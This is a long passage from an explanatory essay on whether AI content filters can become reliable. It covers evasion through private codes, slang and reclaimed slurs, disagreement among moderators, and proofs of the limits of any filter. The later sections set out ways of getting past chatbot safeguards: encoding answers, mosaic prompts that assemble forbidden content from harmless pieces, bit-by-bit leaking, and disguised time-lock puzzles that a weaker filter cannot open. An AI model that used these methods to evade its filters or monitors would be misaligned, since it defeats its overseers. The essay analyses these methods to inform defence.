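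Cunningham predicted that platforms would be able to filter internal properties, such as whether a message is insulting, almost perfectly, even if adversaries had the same AI. An adversary with a copy of the filter would still have to search longer for a variant that got through, and an insult altered until nobody can recognise it no longer insults anyone. He expected the opposite for external properties, such as whether something is genuine, because a forger can keep adjusting a fake until nobody can distinguish it from the real thing.

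AI may well hide who or what wrote a spam message, but it also can't hide the sales pitch from a filter with human-level understanding without hiding it from the customer. *The End of an Arms Race* (2010), a satirical blog post, overlooked this when it predicted that true AI would filter spam optimally but that spammers would have AI too, so spam would become indistinguishable from human writing and the optimal filter would do nothing.

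As evidence, Cunningham cited Meta's reports that nudity, bullying, hate speech and graphic content each became two to five times rarer from 2017 to 2022. He attributed much of the decline to better classifiers. That is plausible, but the figures are Meta's own and don't separate the effect of classifiers from the effects of other changes.

Cunningham expected "contextual violations" to become more common. These are messages that their intended audience recognizes as breaking a policy but an average person does not. After Facebook banned gun sales on Marketplace, people listed gun cases to signal that they were selling guns. When Facebook banned the cases, people began listing gun stickers. Cunningham thought that platforms could detect such messages by giving moderators or models more context, but that they might prefer not to, since removing harmless-looking stickers is awkward to defend.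 He also expected only some adversaries to switch to these disguises, because using them takes effort.

Cunningham acknowledged that his forecast would fail if some disguises remained hard for AI to recognise for a long time. Even then, he expected each new disguise to work only briefly, because a model continually retrained on human-labelled examples would learn to recognise it, and adversaries would have to invent another. Filters would still need repeated patches in that case, though the patches would come faster.

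### Can anyone test the claim?

The claim that a task is "AI-complete" can seem too vague to test. A believer can say that a filter failed because it didn't really understand, or that a supposedly AI-complete task was easier than it looked once a machine has mastered it.

The Winograd sentences show how this can happen. In a 2016 contest, no system did much better than chance. By the end of 2019, one had reached 90.1% on a standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's developers, concluded that success did not demonstrate common sense, let alone intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one task without solving the problem of understanding. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada, 2024) found that language models that did well on the Winograd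 sentences did relatively poorly on some ordinary pronouns that seem easier to people.

Relying on a single benchmark would therefore be a mistake, but the claim that moderation requires human-level understanding does not need the term "AI-complete". If the claim is right, evasion will become harder as models get closer to understanding messages as well as the intended reader does. Researchers can measure both how hard filters are to evade and how well models understand language, and models now match or exceed people on enough language tasks to make the comparison worthwhile.

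Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, which has far less training data than English. Their games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but only 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the human; 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

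Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show that the models in these experiments can solve any problem that people can, because the proof allows for every possible question and a real judge asks only a few. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers that is also relevant to the hidden condition. In that test, the model could supply climbing facts and slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

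Other studies have tested the kinds of understanding that mild insults require. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recognised irony less accurately than people did, but reached human-level accuracy when the researchers added a theory of implied meaning to its instructions. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models came closer than smaller ones to people's interpretations of indirect remarks, but warned against treating this as fully human-like competence.

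Models also do well at moderation itself. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a language model that labels images, videos and text according to a written policy. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of violations found, was within about 0.5% of human moderators' score.

These reading and labelling studies are static tests, which use a fixed set of messages. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the filter's verdicts and rewrites messages in response. A model can match people on every message in a static test and still have weaknesses that an attacker would find. Both sides expect better models to do better on static tests, so adaptive tests are more useful for deciding which side is right.

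Those who expect patching to continue emphasise that behaviour and language change. Scientific American's *Can Facebook Use AI to Fight Online Abuse?* argues that abusers change their behaviour as algorithms develop and that no machine learning system will ever be perfect. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) says moderation needs people because language keeps changing and AI "can only look backward". By contrast, Cunningham expects platforms to employ fewer moderators as accuracy improves, and Willner expects job losses along with new jobs overseeing the AI.

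The evidence on jobs is mixed so far. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that fully automated moderation of tweets would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss a substantial share of hate speech. In its simulations, human reviewers could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets if AI chose which tweets they reviewed first. These results support keeping human moderators for now, but they don't show how many a platform would need if its models understood language better.

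The table lists each side's predictions, which could be checked using adaptive tests and platform records. The predictions in the right-hand column assume that the filter shares the intended reader's knowledge.

| As models improve | If patching never ends | If understanding is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in adaptive tests | Stays well above the static miss rate, because attackers keep finding new weaknesses | Falls towards the miss rate of a careful human reader |
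| Need for patches | Continues, with new evasions replacing old ones | Largely disappears for rewordings, though operators still update policies and facts |
| Human moderators | Remain necessary for spotting new evasions | Review far fewer messages and mainly set policy and oversee the AI |

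## What understanding the words leaves out

A filter could understand language as well as any person and still let forbidden messages through. Two friends may share a private code, or a word may have taken on a new meaning last week. A sentence may be an insult only when certain people say it. Two careful moderators may understand a message in the same way but disagree about whether the policy forbids it. Better language skills would settle few of these cases, because in most of them the filter lacks information or the operator lacks a clear rule. Human moderators have the same problems.

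### Private codes

Suppose Ella and Sam agree at school that "nice weather" will mean "Tom is an idiot" in their game's chat. When Ella types "nice weather today", even a filter that understands English perfectly can't detect the insult, because other players type the same words about the weather. If one use in 10,000 is coded, blocking the phrase stops 9,999 innocent messages for every insult. Better language skills would not help, as computer scientists have also proved formally. The filter would need information about the conversation at school. If Ella and Sam had agreed on the code in the game's chat, a filter that used earlier messages as context could have detected the insult.

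Private codes seriously limit adversaries because they work only between people who are already in touch. Ella can't use hers to insult Tom to his face, because he won't understand it, and a spammer can't use one to sell anything to strangers. Players who had never met could read Toontown's furniture code, so it wasn't private in this sense, and Disney's staff could have read it too.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure this trade-off between disguise and reach. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised each one in seven ways at five strengths, producing 700 messages. Seven language models then judged whether each message contained misinformation and, as a separate task, tried to restore the disguised words.

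When a message contained a single unfamiliar code word, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini decoded it correctly only 40% of the time. But messages needed an average of 2.7 code words before the model missed half of them. It kept flagging messages it could not fully decode, presumably because the remaining words gave them away. Misspelling was even less effective, and the model still caught over 80% of the most heavily misspelled messages.

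This gives the sufficiency claim some support, because it suggests that as a disguise gets heavier, a reader without the key stops understanding the message before the filter stops detecting it. However, no people took part, and a model that has to restore almost the exact words is a poor substitute for a reader who only needs the gist. Fillies and colleagues also argue, but did not test, that a group with a shared background can understand heavier disguises than outsiders can. Ella and Sam are an extreme case of this.

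### Slang that is newer than the filter

Slang is easier to filter than a private code because its users have to teach it to each other, often in public. The same is true of many dog whistles, which sound ordinary to most people but have a second meaning for a particular group.

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied the vocabulary of two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. They asked Llama 3.3, an open language model, to define 300 terms from each forum, and experts marked the answers. When the model received only the term and an explanation of what in-group language is, it defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. When it also received the forum's name, its ideology and ten posts containing the term, it defined 90.3% correctly. The model was the same both times, so information made the difference. Work on antisemitic dog whistles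 in 2023 had already found that extra cues helped models explain them.

The model reached only 73.5% on Stormfront's terms, and giving it ten posts helped little more than giving it one. The researchers suspect this is because Stormfront's members use more acronyms and symbols. One of their greetings stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", which the model interpreted as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". That is a sensible guess, and a clever person who had never been told the phrase might do no better.

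The definition test also didn't require the model to notice that a word needs explaining, which is difficult. In a separate test, models had to decide whether a word belonged to a forum's special vocabulary. The best F1 scores were 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. When shown example posts, most models caught more of the special words but also mistook more ordinary words for special ones.

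Lack of information does not explain every failure. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese-language reviews from the United States, including the phrase translated in its title. Even strong models often failed to detect the codes, although the reviews dated from 2022 or earlier. The codes were hardly new, so the models probably lacked some skill as well.

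### Who is speaking, and whether it is true

In June 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, published *Slurs in Positive Context*, which covers five cases in which Meta had wrongly removed posts containing slurs. In one, a Facebook user in Ecuador had called a friend "my cholo". People have long used "cholo" to demean Indigenous and mixed-race people, but many now use it with pride or affection. A stranger could have typed the same words as an insult. Meta's policy allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, if their intention is clear, and the company restored all five posts after the Board asked about them.

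Writing such an exception into a model's instructions doesn't supply the missing facts about the speaker. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang tested nine moderation systems and language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the community. None of the nine agreed reliably with these judgements, and almost all did worse than chance on the slur for Black people.

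The researchers then told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed slurs were allowed. Its average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for hostile ones. They concluded that the model had become more lenient without becoming better at telling the two apart. The models were mostly small and are now old, so current ones may do better, but they still can't tell who wrote a sentence from the sentence alone.

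The history between two people can matter as much as who they are. "I love your new house" is a compliment from a friend but a threat from a former partner whom the recipient has told to stay away, and a filter needs a record of their past contact to distinguish the two. It also needs the game's calendar to tell whether "free coins for everyone on Saturday" is a true announcement or a scam.

Operators often have such records. Meta (2026) describes an AI system that stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each would have looked harmless to a human reviewer on its own. Another system identified a fake sports shop from the combination of a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Meta chose these examples to promote its technology, but they show that more information can settle a case that can't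 be settled by reading a single message.

Operators can go only so far in this direction. A company that asked users for their ethnicity or sexuality in order to judge their jokes would create a privacy problem worse than the problem it was solving, and an adversary could lie about these traits, which Cunningham calls external properties.

### When good readers disagree

Suppose a game forbids insults and Sam tells Ella, "You play like my grandma." Two moderators may both understand that Sam is teasing Ella about being slow, but one thinks this is an insult and the other thinks it is banter. Neither has misread the message, so understanding it better would not settle their disagreement.

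Researchers often measure such disagreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), ten annotators judged Arabic Facebook posts about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.366 when they relied on their own opinions about what Facebook should remove and 0.522 when they applied Facebook's written rules. A kappa of 1 means that annotators always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce. If annotators forbid half of all posts, two of them would agree about 68% of the time without the rules and 76% with them. The rules helped, but even people who shared a language and much of a culture still often interpreted them differently.

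Disagreement between moderators limits how well any filter can score. If two moderators agree on 76% of messages, every verdict on the remaining 24% will contradict one of them. Even a filter that understood every message perfectly could therefore agree with the two moderators at most 88% of the time on average.

Annotators agree more when most cases are clear. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.813 among annotators who applied Bluesky's moderation labels to Bluesky posts. Agreement is lower for subtle abuse. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of mostly implied abuse on which annotators agreed only moderately, and research suggesting that how harmful a message seems depends partly on the annotator's personality.

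Volunteer moderators on Reddit also overrule each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 forums, most of them political or controversial. About 13.5% of the actions belonged to disputed cases, but this overstates how much people disagree, because in 87% of the disputes a bot acted first and a person had the last word, usually by restoring something the bot had removed. By that count, only 7.79% of the disputes began and ended with a human decision. The paper also attributes 54% of the disputed actions to cases that involved only humans, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.79% figure. Disputes among people may therefore account for about 1% to 7% of all actions.

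The language models that Alipour and colleagues tested did particularly badly on the human disputes. The best of them scored 0.51 on these and 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, on a measure where guessing would score about 0.5. The models received the forum's rules and the comment, but not the conversation around it, so missing information may explain some of their poor performance.

The operator could settle the two moderators' argument about Sam's grandma with a clearer policy that forbids comparing other players to elderly relatives. But the rule would also block "you're as patient as my grandma", and Sam could get around it by switching to his geography teacher. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how large platforms do much the same thing, writing "black and white codes" for their frontline reviewers that grow more exacting as policy teams try to account for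 more edge cases. This makes decisions more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

Adversaries can also exploit disagreement among moderators. A message that half of them would pass gets through half the time, and better language understanding would not fix this, because the moderators already understand the words.

### What human moderators show

If understanding language were enough, human moderators would make few mistakes and seldom need new instructions. Published error rates are only a partial test of this. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake. However, the measure covers automated systems and human reviewers together, according to Meta's *Precision*. In 2024 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta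 publish its audits of how accurately people and software enforce its hate speech policy, in a form that allows comparison between languages. Meta had not shared the data by June 2026.

The results of appeals are more alarming. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under EU law, reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech. It overturned 70% of the refusals overall, with rates from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok, Courthouse News reported. But people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the general error rate must be far lower. Software may also have made some of the platforms' decisions.

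Direct comparisons between human reviewers and language models have produced conflicting results. In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations, according to the Financial Times report summarised by heise online. Some employees complained that the company was moving too fast and not measuring performance well enough. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result on 1,500 social media videos, where professional reviewers beat every model tested, including GPT-4o. The models in that study were older than Meta's, and professional reviewers had supplied the correct answers, which probably favoured the humans. Meta saves money if the models do better, while the researchers work for Zefr, whose business includes this kind of review. I would not put much weight on either result alone.

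Human moderators can go wrong by overlooking context. In one case the Oversight Board reviewed, Meta had removed a single image from an Instagram post that contained several. The image contained no slur. Other images in the post did, but the post as a whole used the word positively. According to The Advocate, the reviewers had focused on the single image and not on its context. They were able to understand the words, and looking at the rest of the post would have settled the matter.

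Moderators are also an imperfect test of the sufficiency claim, because their employers limit how far they may act on what they understand. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that frontline reviewers are largely forbidden to use discretion, since platforms want thousands of them to reach the same verdicts. A model with more time, context and freedom might do better than these reviewers even if it understood the text no better than they do.

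### Patches and updates

Human moderators need new instructions even when no adversary is involved. Meta keeps lists of slurs for different regions. Its *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, last updated in 2022, explains that staff audit the lists every year. Before adding a word, they must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content that contain it. Regional teams can also propose changes between audits.

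This process can be slow, as the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* shows. During Kenya's 2022 elections, many people used "tugeges", from a Kikuyu word for staring in puzzlement, to mock Kikuyu voters they thought had voted without thinking. Meta put the word on its slur list in January 2024. By then Kenyans were also using it for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity. In early 2025 Meta's software removed a comment that used the word to make a political point, and a human moderator upheld the removal on appeal. Meta took the word off the list in July 2025, after the Board asked about it. The moderator may well have understood the comment, but Meta's guidance treated the word as a slur.

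Defenders of the sufficiency claim can fairly reply that people also have to learn new slang, and nobody calls that patching a person. A patch to a block list makes the filter stop a particular string of letters, whereas a reader who learns a new fact can apply it to sentences that nobody has written yet. Meta came closer to patching its moderators when it listed "tugeges" as a slur. If it had told them how Kenyans were using the word and let them judge each comment, it would have been updating their knowledge.

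The vocabulary of the Incels forum shows how much a single update can cover. Of the 1,401 special terms that experts confirmed, 570 contained one of seven word parts, which members keep combining into new words. Someone who learns what the parts mean can more easily work out future words made from them. A block list containing the same parts would also catch the new words, but one of the parts is "cel", so the list would also block "parcel", "cancel" and "celery", which is the Scunthorpe problem. Models can also misapply what they learn. Llama sometimes thought "-cel" was related to excelling.

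The difference is only in name when each update covers one word and adversaries can easily replace that word. Suppose a code word stays in use for L days and the operator takes d days to find out what it means. Whether the operator then adds it to a block list or explains it to a language model, messages get through for the first d days. If people use the word equally often throughout its life, and d is no longer than L, then

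share of coded messages missed = d ÷ L

If the delay is two days, the operator misses 1% of the messages that use a slang term lasting 200 days. If drug dealers change their code word every four days, the operator misses half, and if they change it every two days, the operator misses everything. The language model still causes fewer false alarms than the block list, because it can tell the dealers' messages from many innocent ones. But it won't catch more of the dealers' messages than the block list does unless it can shorten the delay or work out the new word without help.

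Models that understand language better might manage both. An operator can show a model posts from this morning, and ten posts were enough to explain most of the Incels terms, so the objection that AI can only draw on the past is weaker than it sounds. Kath and colleagues describe language models labelling examples of new threats faster than human annotators can. If a model finds and reads the posts by itself, d could fall from days to hours, and operators would no longer need to see each evasion before responding.

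Adversaries could respond by flooding a service with misleading examples. In the test by de Kock and colleagues, the examples for one word were misleading by accident. Incels use "apache" in a joke mocking transgender people, but all ten posts the model received were about helicopters.

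## What the impossibility proofs show

Missing information, vague rules and limited skill explain most of the failures described so far, and an operator could in principle reduce all of them. Computer scientists have also proved that under certain assumptions no filter can be free of errors. Whether this matters for a game's chat or a chatbot depends on those assumptions, which are often stronger than they look.

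### Policies that no algorithm can decide

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, considered a language model that can produce any finite string of characters. They proved that a filter can avoid both misses and false alarms if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm, given any output, always finishes and correctly determines whether the policy forbids it.

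A ban on certain phrases is decidable, because a program can search the text for them and stop when it reaches the end. The standard example of an undecidable problem is Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of telling, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had written a checker that always got this right. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

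This problem arises for filters when a policy concerns what a program does. Suppose a chatbot may write programs for its users, but not programs that delete files. Anyone could wrap an existing program in a second one that runs the first in isolation and deletes a file if the first ever stops. The second program breaks the policy exactly when the first one stops, so a perfect filter would solve the halting problem. For instance, a program might search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and delete a file if it found one. To judge that program correctly, the filter would have to determine whether Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is true.

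The general theorem is proved in two directions. If an algorithm can decide the policy, the operator can use it as the filter. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter could decide the policy for any string by searching for a prompt (the message a user sends to a chatbot) that makes the model produce that string, then checking whether the filter blocks it. This proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so a filter that is itself a language model faces the same limit as a block list. Random choices don't help either, because if the policy is undecidable, every randomised filter is wrong at least half the time on some output.

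The theorem also implies that when the policy is undecidable, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If there were only finitely many errors, the operator could list them as exceptions, and the filter and the list together would be perfect, which is impossible. A patched filter is still a filter, so infinitely many errors remain after any finite number of patches. The operator can avoid misses altogether by making the filter strict enough, but it will then block infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues warn against assuming that these false alarms are harmless, since a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy.

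Whether an ordinary content policy is undecidable depends on how the operator defines it. Suppose a game defines an insult as anything that a panel of five moderators would call an insult after reading it for a minute. The panel always gives an answer within a minute, so a computer that could simulate the panel could decide the policy. Amer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can identify every message that would lead its recipient to do harm, but the recipient in that proof carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion".

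A limit on message length also removes the obstacle in principle. There are finitely many messages of up to 100 characters, so a complete table of correct verdicts exists, and a filter could look each message up. Every real chatbot has some length limit, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any of them. But nobody could write the table down, because even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ messages of exactly 100 characters. And for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every length limit.

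The theorem also doesn't set a minimum for a filter's average error. A model produces some outputs far more often than others, so some finite set will account for more than 9,999 of every 10,000 outputs. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs in this set has no misses and wrongly blocks fewer than one output in 10,000. The same argument works for any tolerance above zero, but it doesn't provide a general method for building the filter.

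A low average error is less reassurance against somebody who chooses messages in order to cause errors. Suppose that one use in 1,000 comes from an adversary, who succeeds one time in 20 and does 100 units of harm with each success. The expected harm is then at least

1/1,000 × 1/20 × 100 = 0.005 units per use

or 5,000 units per million uses, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake with anyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy of this kind specify a tolerable error rate, for a stated use and a stated adversary, and not demand perfection.

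An operator can sometimes enforce a rule exactly by waiting until a program runs. No filter can tell from the text of every program whether it will delete a file, but a monitor can watch the program run and stop it when it is about to delete one. The monitor needs a complete list of harmful actions and must see each action in time to prevent it. This approach suits chatbots that operate other software, but it doesn't work against an insult, which does its harm when someone reads it.

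Human moderators face the same limit, unless the human mind can do something that no algorithm can. We don't expect moderators to settle every mathematical conjecture before approving a program. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that a filter that could read as well as a human moderator would perform worse than the moderator.

### The unknown decoding rule

Private codes can defeat a filter even if messages are short and the policy is simple. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved this for chatbots in *LLM Censorship*. They had first applied the undecidability argument to programs, but acknowledged that it does not technically apply to real computers, whose memory is limited, so they wanted a result that would hold for messages of limited length.

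The theorem assumes that the chatbot can put its answer into any code the user specifies, and that the user may have a decoding rule that the filter lacks. It also assumes that if an answer is forbidden, so is any coded version the recipient can decode. Under these assumptions, the filter has to permit everything or nothing.

To see why, suppose there are four possible messages, and the policy forbids only "Ella smells". A code matches each message with exactly one other message or with itself, so the recipient can always recover the original. Each of the three codes in the table swaps the insult with one innocent message and leaves the other two unchanged.

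| Message the filter sees | Meaning in code 1 | Meaning in code 2 | Meaning in code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice weather | Ella smells | Nice weather | Nice weather |
| Good game | Good game | Ella smells | Good game |
| See you later | See you later | See you later | Ella smells |
| Ella smells | Nice weather | Good game | See you later |

If the recipient might be using code 1, "nice weather" might be the insult, so the filter has to block it. It also has to block "good game" because of code 2 and "see you later" because of code 3, so it can't permit anything. The only exception is a policy that forbids nothing, because then a code has no forbidden meaning to hide. The general proof works the same way, since as long as at least one message is permitted and at least one is forbidden, some code swaps them.

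The conclusion depends heavily on the word "might". Ordinary policies do not forbid a sentence just because somebody could have a code for it. A game with such a policy would have to block even remarks about the weather. If the policy concerns what a message means to an ordinary reader, a moderator is right to allow "nice weather". If it concerns what Sam will understand, the moderator will occasionally be wrong, but can still weigh the small chance of a code against the certainty that blocking the phrase would annoy everyone else. The theorem excludes this trade-off because it treats every possible code as a reason to block.

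This also explains why a length limit can exempt a filter from one theorem but not the other. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns a fixed set of forbidden strings, whereas the policy in Glukhov's theorem depends on what the recipient can decode. A table of verdicts cannot list the right answer for "nice weather" if that answer depends on the recipient.

Chatbot operators can also filter the request as well as the answer. Ella and Sam agreed on their code at school, where no filter could monitor them, but a chatbot has to learn a code from somebody, often in the same conversation, so a filter that checks requests may find it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters, and they did not consider classifiers that read a model's internal state. They still expect request filters to have difficulty, because a request can include a complicated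 procedure for encoding the answer, and sometimes the only way to find out what a procedure does is to run it.

In 2023 the assumption that chatbots could apply any code was doubtful, because they often made mistakes. *Position* (2024), the conference version of the same work, argues that the risk grows as models become more powerful and gain tools for running programs. Progress in AI may therefore not favour the filter, since it improves the chatbot's ability to write in code as well as the filter's ability to understand text. A human moderator who saw only the coded answer would have no advantage over the filter.

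### Harmless pieces of a forbidden whole

A filter that could decode every code could still miss a forbidden message that arrived in permitted pieces. Glukhov and colleagues call requests for such pieces mosaic prompts. Their example is ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ordinary software needs many of the same functions. A person could request the parts in separate conversations and put them together afterwards, and a filter that checked each conversation separately would never process the whole program. Isaac Asimov used much the same idea as a loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. In his story, several robots each take a seemingly innocent step, and together they poison someone.

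Even a chatbot that can answer only "yes" or "no" can leak a forbidden text if it will answer any number of questions about it, because a user can recover the text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a text of 100 characters would take 800 questions. Toontown's players relied on the same principle when they spelled out passwords in furniture. Restricting the answers alone is therefore never completely safe unless the chatbot can give only one answer, although an operator could also restrict the questions.

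Pieces are useful only to someone who knows how to assemble them. Any chatbot will supply the letters of a forbidden message, but a person who knows how to arrange them already has the message. The method is therefore most dangerous where the parts are hard to make and easy to combine, as may be the case with software. It matters much less for insults, because anyone who can assemble one could have written it. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators have to assess the danger case by case.

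Better language understanding would not solve this problem. A human moderator who approves one harmless function cannot know what else the user has requested or from whom. Records of the user's other conversations would help only if the user had requested all the pieces from the same service. Glukhov and colleagues propose treating this as a computer security problem, in which the operator assumes that some bad messages will get through and limits what untrusted users and their messages can reach.

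### Prompts that take time to open

Operators want filters to be fast and cheap, so most filters use much less computing power than the chatbots they protect. The largest version of Meta's filter, Llama Guard, has about 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while leading chatbots have far more. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an adversary can exploit such a gap. If certain widely held cryptographic assumptions are correct, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

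The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares such a puzzle to a box that nobody can open until a set time has passed. Opening the box requires a long calculation. Each step needs the result of the one before, so sharing the work among many computers does not speed it up.

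In the original version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, publishes the product and chooses a starting number. The solver squares the starting number, divides by the product and keeps only the remainder, then squares the remainder, and so on for a set number of steps. The last remainder is the key to the box. If the primes are 7 and 11, the product is 77, and ten squarings starting from 2 give

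4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

so the key is 16. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, which is 1,024. The maker divides 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and works out 2⁴ = 16 directly. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product, which makes the puzzle quick to set and slow to solve.

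Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own. Cryptographers believe it because nobody has found one in decades. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle. Newer versions rely on other assumptions, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof would work with all of these versions.

A filter could block anything that looked like a puzzle, so the adversary in the proof has to disguise the puzzle. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices, such as tossing a coin to decide between "hello" and "hi". The adversary locks a harmful request in a puzzle, makes the result look like a series of coin tosses, and uses these to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the coin tosses from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle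 cannot tell these coin tosses from real ones, so if it passes innocent prompts, it will pass this one too.

Ordinary chatbots do not read prompts in this way. Ball and colleagues designed the model for their proof, which establishes only that some models defeat every filter that runs much faster than they do. They concede that the model's behaviour may seem contrived, but reply that a regulator who imposed a filter on a model without being able to inspect it would have to allow for such a model. They also compare their result to a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. Researchers have since found related weaknesses in deployed products, according to Quanta Magazine.

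The gap in computing power also has to be large. If solving the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters limited to about t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the puzzle took a million steps, the theorem would apply to a filter limited to 1,000 steps but not to one that could run 500,000. The proof does not give a value of ε for real systems, so an operator cannot use it to calculate how large a filter a particular chatbot needs.

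An operator can check the chatbot's answers as well as the prompts. In the proof, the model solves the puzzle and then answers the harmful request in the usual way, so a second filter could still block the answer if its harm were easy to recognise. Rewriting suspicious prompts is less certain to help, because Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that make limited edits to a prompt, provided that a hidden watermark could survive the same edits.

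### Answers whose harm appears later

A separate theorem covers filters that check a model's answers. The published version of Ball, Gluch and colleagues' work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), illustrates the difficulty with a complex business plan written by an AI. The plan cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. A filter might understand every sentence of the plan and still fail to predict the result.

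They proved that for any model that produces harmless answers, there could be a second model whose answers are harmful but look the same to every efficient filter. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof again hides a puzzle in the wording, but this one takes too long for either the model or the filter to solve. Only the measure of harm, which represents what eventually happens in the world, is given enough time to solve it. Unlike the codes in Glukhov's theorem, the puzzle does not require the model and the recipient to share a secret, since anyone who spends long enough can solve it.

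Both the second model and the measure of harm were constructed for the proof. Ball and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not apply where harm is easy to recognise, because an output filter is then easy to build. Insults are usually easy to recognise, since they hurt only if their target notices them. Harm from business advice may not be, and a human expert reviewing the plan could miss the same consequences as the filter.

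### How much power a filter needs

The theorem about prompts gives some support to the view that better understanding could end the need for patches. Opening the puzzle takes only time, so a filter with as much time as the model could open it too. This is close to the intended-reader argument, but it adds computing power to what a filter must share with the reader. Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's.

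But they have not proved that such a filter would succeed. The 2025 version of their paper includes a theorem that if an adversary shares a secret key with the model, the filter fails even with much more computing power than the model has, because it lacks the key. A filter that reads English as well as anyone could also still run out of time on the squarings, because skill with language is different from computing power.

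Matching the model's power would take far more computing than even the 16% that OpenAI has spent on safety reasoning in some launches. Layered filters like Roblox's would not work against the prompts in the proof, because a small filter that cannot distinguish them from innocent ones has no basis for passing them on to a larger one. The larger filter would have to check every message.

Ball and colleagues mention in passing another difficulty with a filter as powerful as the chatbot. Operators who do not trust the chatbot to refuse harmful requests need some reason to trust an equally powerful filter. If they have such a reason, they might do better to use the filter's model as the chatbot.

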